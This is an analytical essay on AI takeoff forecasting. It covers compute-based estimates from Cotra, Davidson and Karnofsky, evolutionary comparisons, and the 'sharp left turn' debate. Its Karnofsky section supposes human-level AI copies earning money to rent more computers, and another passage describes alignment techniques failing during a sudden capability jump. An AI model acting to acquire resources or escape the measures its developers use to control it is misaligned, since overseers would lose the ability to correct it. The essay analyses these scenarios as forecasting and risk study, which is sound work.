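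Whether threefold annual algorithmic progress counts as a paradigm shift is mostly a matter of definition. Yudkowsky had written that even a modest change within deep learning would spoil Cotra's calculation if it halved compute requirements faster than every two years, and threefold annual progress halves them in under eight months. He was right about this, and for close to the reason he gave. The record gives less support to his broader claim that no estimate of this kind could be useful, because a better figure for one ordinary input would have removed most of the error. His forecasts are also harder to score than Cotra's, because he declined to publish a probability distribution, while she published hers along with the spreadsheet.

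Cotra's forecast hasn't yet failed. She gave a tenfold rise in economic growth only a 10 percent chance by 2031, and it hasn't happened. When Alexander says she was about twenty years too late, he is comparing her forecast with what people now expect, and those expectations could be wrong. AI might match people at most intellectual work in 2030 and still take many years to transform the economy, because factories, power stations and laws take time to change.

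This defence works better for Cotra's 2052 date than for her model. She forecast the rate of algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, and we can already see that her forecast was far too low. If the economy is transformed in 2052 after all, it will probably be for reasons her model left out. She doesn't seem to have relied on this defence herself, and by 2022 she had already moved her median to 2040.

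Cotra's successors have mostly kept effective compute as the measure of progress and replaced the biological estimates. Crox did this in an updated version of Davidson's model. Alexander reports that it predicts human-level AI in 2030 and attributes this to the faster growth figures, but those alone only moved the date from about 2040 to 2034. Much of the remaining change came from cutting the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a figure Crox based on how much AI research the models of 2024 could already do. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has praised Cotra's framework but also used his own estimates of the requirement instead of her anchors. Forecasters who wanted a number in 2020 had some excuse for using biology, because there were hardly any useful AI systems to extrapolate from.

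## What a compute total can and cannot say about the shape of takeoff

Someone who knew for certain that 10^41 FLOP is enough to produce general intelligence would still not know how abruptly AI will advance. The shape of takeoff depends on how ability rises as compute increases toward that total, and on how fast AI projects increase the compute they use.

### Two curves under one ceiling

The share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform could reach 100 percent at 10^41 FLOP of training compute along curves with different shapes. On a smooth curve, the share starts at zero at 10^25 FLOP and gains 6.25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, passing 20 percent at about 10^28 FLOP. On a curve with a late jump, the share is still only 20 percent at 10^40 FLOP, and the last tenfold increase adds the other 80 points.

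Both curves are consistent with a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP, which only requires a curve to reach 100 percent somewhere before that point. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as it has recently, going from 20 to 100 percent takes about twelve years on the smooth curve and one year on the other. A curve that jumps at 10^30 FLOP would also be consistent with the ceiling.

The shape of takeoff also depends on what the vertical axis measures. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's complaint that people picture the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as about equal to the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. The first gap is immense and the second trivial when measured by neurons, brain structure or the evolutionary work behind the difference. An AI that improved steadily on such a scale might take decades to get from mouse to chimpanzee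 and then pass through the whole human range very quickly. Employers would see this as a sudden change, even though a neuroscientist would see steady progress.

To infer how fast capability rises with compute from evolution's total, a forecaster would have to attach dates to it, and the result is absurd. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, which is 1 percent of the 600 million years in Cotra's count. If nervous systems computed at a steady rate throughout, everything that separates us from that ancestor evolved during the last 1 percent of the computation. An AI project whose compute grew 10.7-fold a year would add 1 percent, and so cover the same gap, in a day and a half.

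But worms, fish and insects did nearly all of that last 1 percent of the computation, and it had hardly anything to do with changes in one family of apes. Christiano's objection to the hominin argument also applies here. If selection hardly favoured science and technology for most of those 600 million years, the computation done in that time doesn't show how hard these abilities were to find.

### Animal brains as a ladder

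In a 2018 interview, Christiano compared what natural selection had achieved with brains of different sizes, a comparison that doesn't depend on dates. He went from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, and said each step is roughly one order of magnitude in computing power. Neuron counts for a similar series loosely fit this.

| Animal | Neurons | Times the animal above |
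|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^6 | |
| Frog | 1.6 × 10^7 | 16 |
| Pigeon | 3.1 × 10^8 | 19 |
| Dog | 2.3 × 10^9 | 7 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.8 × 10^10 | 12 |
| Human | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3 |

The ladder compares the compute needed to run different brains, which has to be converted into training compute. In Cotra's formula, the number of training examples grows with the 0.8 power of a model's size, so training compute grows with the 1.8 power, and a model ten times as large needs about 63 times as much. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate, a tenfold increase in model size would take about 21 months. The step from chimpanzee to human would take ten months, or about a year and a half if effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year. That is fast, but progress doesn't speed up as it nears the human level.

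It is much harder to say what an AI on each step could do. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, define a dog-level AI as a network that would do about as well as a dog if it controlled a dog's body in place of the brain. Such a network might be far better than people at something dogs never attempt. Christiano noted in the same interview that a program can beat people at chess with much less computing power than an insect has, and he found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would far outcompete human scientists. Neuron counts can also overstate ability, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do.

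AI also learns things in a different order from evolution, in which language came late, whereas developers taught it to AI early. The ladder gives a rough idea of how much a tenfold increase in brain size has improved abilities in nature, which is some evidence for steady improvement, but it doesn't show at which step AI would start to transform the economy.

### A limit on how slow takeoff can be

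Anson Ho, who surveyed the evolutionary arguments about takeoff in 2021, thought the evolution anchor puts a very rough limit on how slow takeoff can be. If the anchor gives a latest date for transformative AI, takeoff has to be over by then.

The reasoning is valid. After allowing for better algorithms, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is about 12 orders of magnitude short of the ceiling. If takeoff started now, it could last at most 12 years at the recent growth rate, or 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. But under Cotra's limits on growth, the ceiling would be reached around 2104, which raises the maximum to 78 years. Ho's limit therefore depends mostly on the assumed growth rate.

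The limit is also only a maximum, so whatever its value, it can't rule out a takeoff of a week. It also doesn't show whether progress is continuous, which was the question Ho wanted to answer, because a twelve-year takeoff could consist of eleven years of little progress followed by a jump.

Ho sorted comparisons with evolution by whether they concern the search for a mind, the mind it finds, or the effects of that mind on the world. The compute total belongs to the first two groups, while the speed of humanity's rise belongs to the third. Ho was also more comfortable using such comparisons to show that something is plausible than to derive numbers, which seems wise here.

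### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made the most detailed attempt to estimate something a compute total leaves out, which is how much less compute would be enough for a partly capable AI. He kept Cotra's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020. His median requirement for AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP, and he guessed that 10^32 would be enough for AI that can perform 20 percent of them. That gap is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

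The evidence for the gap is a mixture.

| Evidence | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| The requirement itself, and the weakness of existing AI | under 9 |
| How AI improves with training compute | about 5 |
| How people and animals improve with brain size | about 2 |
| The difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than otherwise |
| Different horizon lengths for easy and hard tasks | over 5 |

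For the first row, Davidson judged that 10^27 FLOP would not be enough for 20 percent of tasks, which leaves a gap of nine orders of magnitude to 10^36. For the second, he noted that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size. For the last, he supposed that feedback every ten seconds is enough to learn the easier tasks while the hardest need feedback over a month, a difference of slightly more than five orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that none of these figures is a measurement of the gap.

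The length of takeoff is the gap divided by the yearly growth in effective compute, with both measured in orders of magnitude. The table gives the result for the expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and the observed growth of 10.7-fold a year in Astral Codex Ten's figures.

| Gap | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 7.2 | 3.9 |
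| 8 orders of magnitude | 14.4 | 7.8 |

The error that made Cotra's median date wrong would therefore also nearly halve the estimated length of takeoff. Uncertainty about the gap matters more, since it changes that estimate by a factor of eight.

So far the calculation assumes that nobody uses the improving AI to do research. Davidson borrowed a standard economic model of automation to include this. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the amount of research done each year is multiplied by something between

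1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20 percent of tasks speeds research up by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half speeds it up by a factor of 2 to 8. The lower figure in each range assumes that AI only matches human output on the tasks it takes over. The higher figure, roughly the cube of the lower one, assumes unlimited copies of the AI, but the tasks left to people still limit the speedup. The exponent of three is Davidson's best guess at how severe this bottleneck is, based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant.

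Faster research improves chips and algorithms, which makes larger effective training runs affordable, and these runs produce AI that can automate more tasks. In the simulation with Davidson's best guesses, this loop cuts takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. Applying the same 2.5-fold reduction to the table's gap of four orders of magnitude shortens 7.2 years to 2.9 and 3.9 years to 1.6. These figures are rough because the loop is weak at first and strong at the end, and the measured growth may already include some help from AI.

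Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. The median time from 20 to 100 percent was 2.9 years. A tenth of the takeoffs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks, within a year of reaching 100 percent. These results suggest that a continuous takeoff could still be too fast for most governments to pass a law about it in time.

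Evolution's total plays a small part in Davidson's takeoff model. He sampled the compute requirement from Cotra's distribution, which he raised by one order of magnitude because his AI has to do more than her transformative model. He also reduced the probability that the requirement exceeds evolution's computation from 10 percent to 4 percent. The requirement was the most important input for takeoff speed, ahead of the gap. When he lowered its median to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

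A low compute requirement for full automation speeds up takeoff in two ways. It leaves less room for a gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them, because even the 20 percent system needs more compute than existing systems. Developers will also probably reach the gap while their largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. They can then cross much of it just by using a larger share, which Davidson thought could triple each year for a while.

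For a fixed compute requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation forward, because AI that is good enough to help with research arrives earlier. With a requirement of 10^39 FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, Davidson's model reaches full automation in 2050, 12 years before Cotra's model reaches transformative AI. Someone who uses the evolution anchor to argue for late AI should therefore say what they expect from the weaker systems that come first.

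All this concerns what AI could do, which Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* separates from how fast AI changes the world. That speed also depends on regulation, caution and physical equipment. A country could have AI capable of all office work but forbid its use for most of that work. Delays could also shrink as AI improves, so that its effects arrive faster than its abilities did.

For these effects, the report turns Christiano's test of a gradual takeoff into the ratio of one doubling time of world output to the next. Between 1500 and 1913, the doubling time fell from 539 years to 223, then 83, then 33, so each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the one before. The ratios since then have all been below two. Christiano expected ratios of about two during takeoff. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four, and gave a probability of more than 20 percent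 to a ratio above eight, which would be far more abrupt than anything in the past thousand years.

The model has held up fairly well as a tool, though its numbers have held up less well. A later reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post that announced the model, wrote that it was "unfortunately" still the best model of takeoff in the world.

### Chimpanzees as evidence for the gap

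One row of the evidence table in Davidson's compute-based model still draws on the hominin argument, because it uses data about brains. Davidson cites data suggesting that a person with a 10 percent larger brain scores about five IQ points higher. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10 percent increases, so it would add about 120 points, which he thinks is enough to go from performing 20 percent of tasks to performing all of them. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times as much training compute, the gap between those two levels is two orders of magnitude. If training compute only has to grow in proportion to brain size, as it would for a child's learning, the gap is one order of magnitude.

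He calls this extrapolating "heroically" and adds that comparing chimpanzees with humans gives a similar result. A human brain is up to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. By the same rule, a model four times as large needs 16 times as much training compute, an increase that would take 14 months at the recent growth rate. This is the same inference from hominins to AI that was made earlier, but with the gap measured in compute instead of years.

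Shulman makes the translation more explicitly in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, where he compares our larger brains and longer childhoods to a bigger model that trains for longer. A brain that is four times as large and takes twice as long to mature has done eight times as much computation by adulthood. On this view, hominins went through no discontinuity, and less than an order of magnitude more compute can make an enormous difference in AI.

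The evidence from brains has a modest effect on Davidson's central estimate. Without it, a forecaster might choose a gap of five orders of magnitude instead of four, and takeoff at the recent growth rate would last about five years instead of four. The evidence matters much more in his strongest case for a fast takeoff, where he treats IQ and brain size as the only evidence about how ability grows with scale within the human range and estimates a gap of about one order of magnitude.

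I would give it little weight even there. People with larger and smaller brains share one basic design and do much the same things, better or worse. AI systems are already superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so they can take over a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before they match a person at the rest. Davidson acknowledges that the argument from brains leaves out this unevenness, which makes the gap wider.

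Davidson also considered a version of the hominin argument that avoids Christiano's objection. Suppose natural selection had favoured running speed all along, producing cheetahs and then, by accident, humans, who are slow on foot but invent cars and rockets. A change in what selection favoured could not then explain the jump. He replied that this case is imaginary, that one example is weak evidence anyway, and that AI research differs from evolution in important ways. He estimated about a 6 percent chance of a large discontinuity around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once.

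### How many copies can run

Karnofsky drew a different conclusion about takeoff from Cotra's estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has just trained the first human-level AI already has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s:

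10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train a model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. The copies would be equal in number to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and to over a thousand times the workforce that Intel or Google employed. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on fewer.

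Karnofsky chose figures that suit an early arrival, around 2036, and pointed out that a later arrival would only make the population of copies larger. The next table repeats the division for several compute requirements. The compute needed to run a copy also varies, because a larger training run would probably produce a larger model.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Running cost (FLOP/s) | Copies for one year |
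|---|---|---|
| 10^28, Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^16 | 30,000 |
| 10^30, Karnofsky's example | 10^14 | 300 million |
| 10^36, Davidson's median | 10^16 | 3 trillion |
| 10^41, the evolution anchor | 10^18 | 3 quadrillion |

The number of AI copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. Davidson estimates about 10 trillion copies for a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP. That figure follows if training lasted four months and all the same machines then ran copies.

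The evolution figure in the table is too high for any real project, since better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for training. If they made training 100,000 times as efficient without reducing the computation needed to run the model, the project would perform 10^36 operations and could still run about 30 billion copies for a year afterwards, roughly four times the number of people alive. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats 10 billion copies as the point where AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's.

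This suggests that if the compute requirement is high, human-level AI will arrive late but abruptly. In one of Davidson's examples, 20,000 researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 years of work. By the time human-level AI arrives, a doubling is a hundred times harder and takes four million years of work. If training took 10^32 FLOP over four months, a tenth of the machines used could run 100 million copies at 10^16 FLOP/s each, and they would finish in about two weeks if the work divided up perfectly. Davidson allows a month. If training took only 10^28 FLOP over the same period, a tenth of the machines needed could run only 10,000 copies, half the number of human researchers, and AI would hardly speed up the work.

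Davidson's simulations nevertheless show slower takeoffs when the requirement is high. This is compatible with Karnofsky's calculation, which gives the number of copies available on the day the full requirement is met, because the simulations measure how many years AI takes to reach that point from 20 percent of tasks.

Whether the arrival of all those copies is a shock depends on how capable the previous models were. Suppose a model trained with a tenth of the compute can do 95 percent of the same work. Trillions of copies of it could already be running, so the final model would add relatively little. If the earlier model can do only 20 percent, the world goes from having almost no artificial researchers to having more of them than people. Karnofsky's calculation therefore implies that a jump would matter more if it happened, but the size of the jump still depends on how steeply capability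 rises with the last increases in training compute.

A surplus of computing power can also make the arrival of advanced AI more gradual. Developers can often make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the model. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that a developer with enough chips to run trillions of copies could use this tradeoff to automate everything with 10 to 1,000 times less training compute. Including the tradeoff in his model brought full automation forward by about five years.

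The copies calculation is still used, but with smaller numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A commenter on the essay attributed the smaller number of copies to the early date. If AI arrives soon, the world will have built fewer chips and can run only millions or tens of millions of copies. This is Karnofsky's reasoning in reverse, with an early arrival leaving fewer copies to work on improving AI, although their speed would make up for much of the difference.

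### The sharp left turn

People kept using the hominin argument after the move to compute-based forecasts. Yudkowsky and Christiano again discussed chimpanzees at length when they resumed their takeoff debate in 2021, a year after Cotra's report. Yudkowsky still concluded from the comparison that a small change to a mind's design can greatly increase its ability. Evolution's compute total had no bearing on this, since the dispute was only about evolution's last small step.

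A later version, the "sharp left turn", predicts that AI will suddenly become much more general and that the techniques developers use to make it behave as intended will fail at the same time. Its supporters often point out that natural selection built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than selection could have given them. Training might likewise build something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training could add them.

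Pope's 2023 reply argues that human abilities shot up because culture removed a bottleneck in passing on learning, without any sudden improvement in brains. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time natural selection makes one. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as selection.

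Pope argues that AI development has no bottleneck of that size. Developers put most of their compute into one large model instead of spreading it across billions of short-lived learners that are then deleted. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses much more compute than the last. If every model takes ten times as much as the one before, perfect reuse of all earlier training would add only 11 percent to the newest model's compute.

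Psychological research gives this account some support. In one widely cited comparison, young children were far better than chimpanzees at social skills such as learning by imitation, but not much better at understanding physical objects. If humans owe most of their advantage to accumulated knowledge, language models start in a very different position from early hominins, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing.

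One critic objected that many animals learn from their parents, so by Pope's reasoning they should have built civilisations too. The critic listed other possible causes of the human rise, including a race to outwit rivals and selection for tameness, and concluded that nobody knows which one it was. Another participant replied that lions teach their young to hunt but each generation passes on about as much as the last, whereas human knowledge accumulates. This explains why lions haven't built civilisations, but not what started the accumulation in humans. That uncertainty weakens the argument for a sharp left turn more than it weakens Pope's, because expecting AI to repeat the human rise requires knowing what caused it.

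Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that AI might have its own bottleneck. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, also improved without new data and became superhuman within days. The language models of 2023 could not do this, because repeated training on the same text soon stopped helping. Byrnes expected that takeoff could be fast if somebody made such autonomous learning work in a general system.

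Pope thought that no sane developer would do what was needed to recreate the human case, such as letting a far more powerful learning process run without supervision. Byrnes also objected to this, replying that somebody might do it even if most developers did not.

A critic called the autonomous learning scenario the standard argument for a large algorithmic leap, applied to one possible algorithm. The critic argued that if autonomous learning began as much less efficient than training on text, developers would keep training on text and switch gradually as the new method improved. The evidence since then favours the critic. Developers train reasoning models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which is a step towards what Byrnes described. Progress sped up around the time these models appeared, but it did not leap within days. A method that lets a model go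 on learning indefinitely in any field could still have a bigger effect.

Pope thought a fast takeoff was possible through two feedback loops, AI that does research on AI and AI that improves its own training data. Neither works like human culture, so the speed of the human rise is no evidence of how fast they would run. In discussions of scale, supporters of the hominin argument still reply that if going from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's unlocked language, going well beyond a human's might unlock something just as new. That is possible, and no compute estimate can rule it out, but it gives no reason to expect the next such ability at any particular scale.

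### Measuring automation directly

Forecasters now have better evidence about these feedback loops than evolution could provide, because AI has started to do AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

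A model can lead a project while people still do the parts that limit its speed, so leading 26 percent of the work differs from automating 26 percent of the tasks. If the two were the same, Davidson's formula would give a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5, and AI research at Anthropic would have passed the 20 percent mark from which he measures the time to full automation. His median estimate of that time is 4.3 years for AI research, longer than for the whole economy, which would put full automation around the end of 2030. Six months of data from one company is also not much to extrapolate from. The rise is still far steeper than the smooth curve at the start of this section would allow.

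METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Astral Codex Ten reported in February 2026 that the AI Futures team, which forecasts takeoff, guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. Models were then about to reach one working day, which is about four doublings short of three weeks and about six short of three months. METR's data can show how long a doubling takes, so this approach gives a date for the start of takeoff without estimating what a mind requires. The date depends on the team's guess and on whether success at test tasks carries over to research.

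Cotra now discusses takeoff without the evolution anchor. In a recent essay she supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace physical technology would then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve its own software for some months, with little visible effect on the physical world, and then produce centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slower takeoff think AI can't improve itself that quickly until it has also automated chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain, so the change will take years and people will see it coming. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up science only modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

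Cotra thinks this disagreement explains most of the remaining dispute about how dangerous AI is, now that even many sceptics expect something they would call human-level AI within ten years. The disagreement depends on how far software can improve without new chips and how quickly robots can build factories. Even an exact estimate of evolution's computation can't settle either question.
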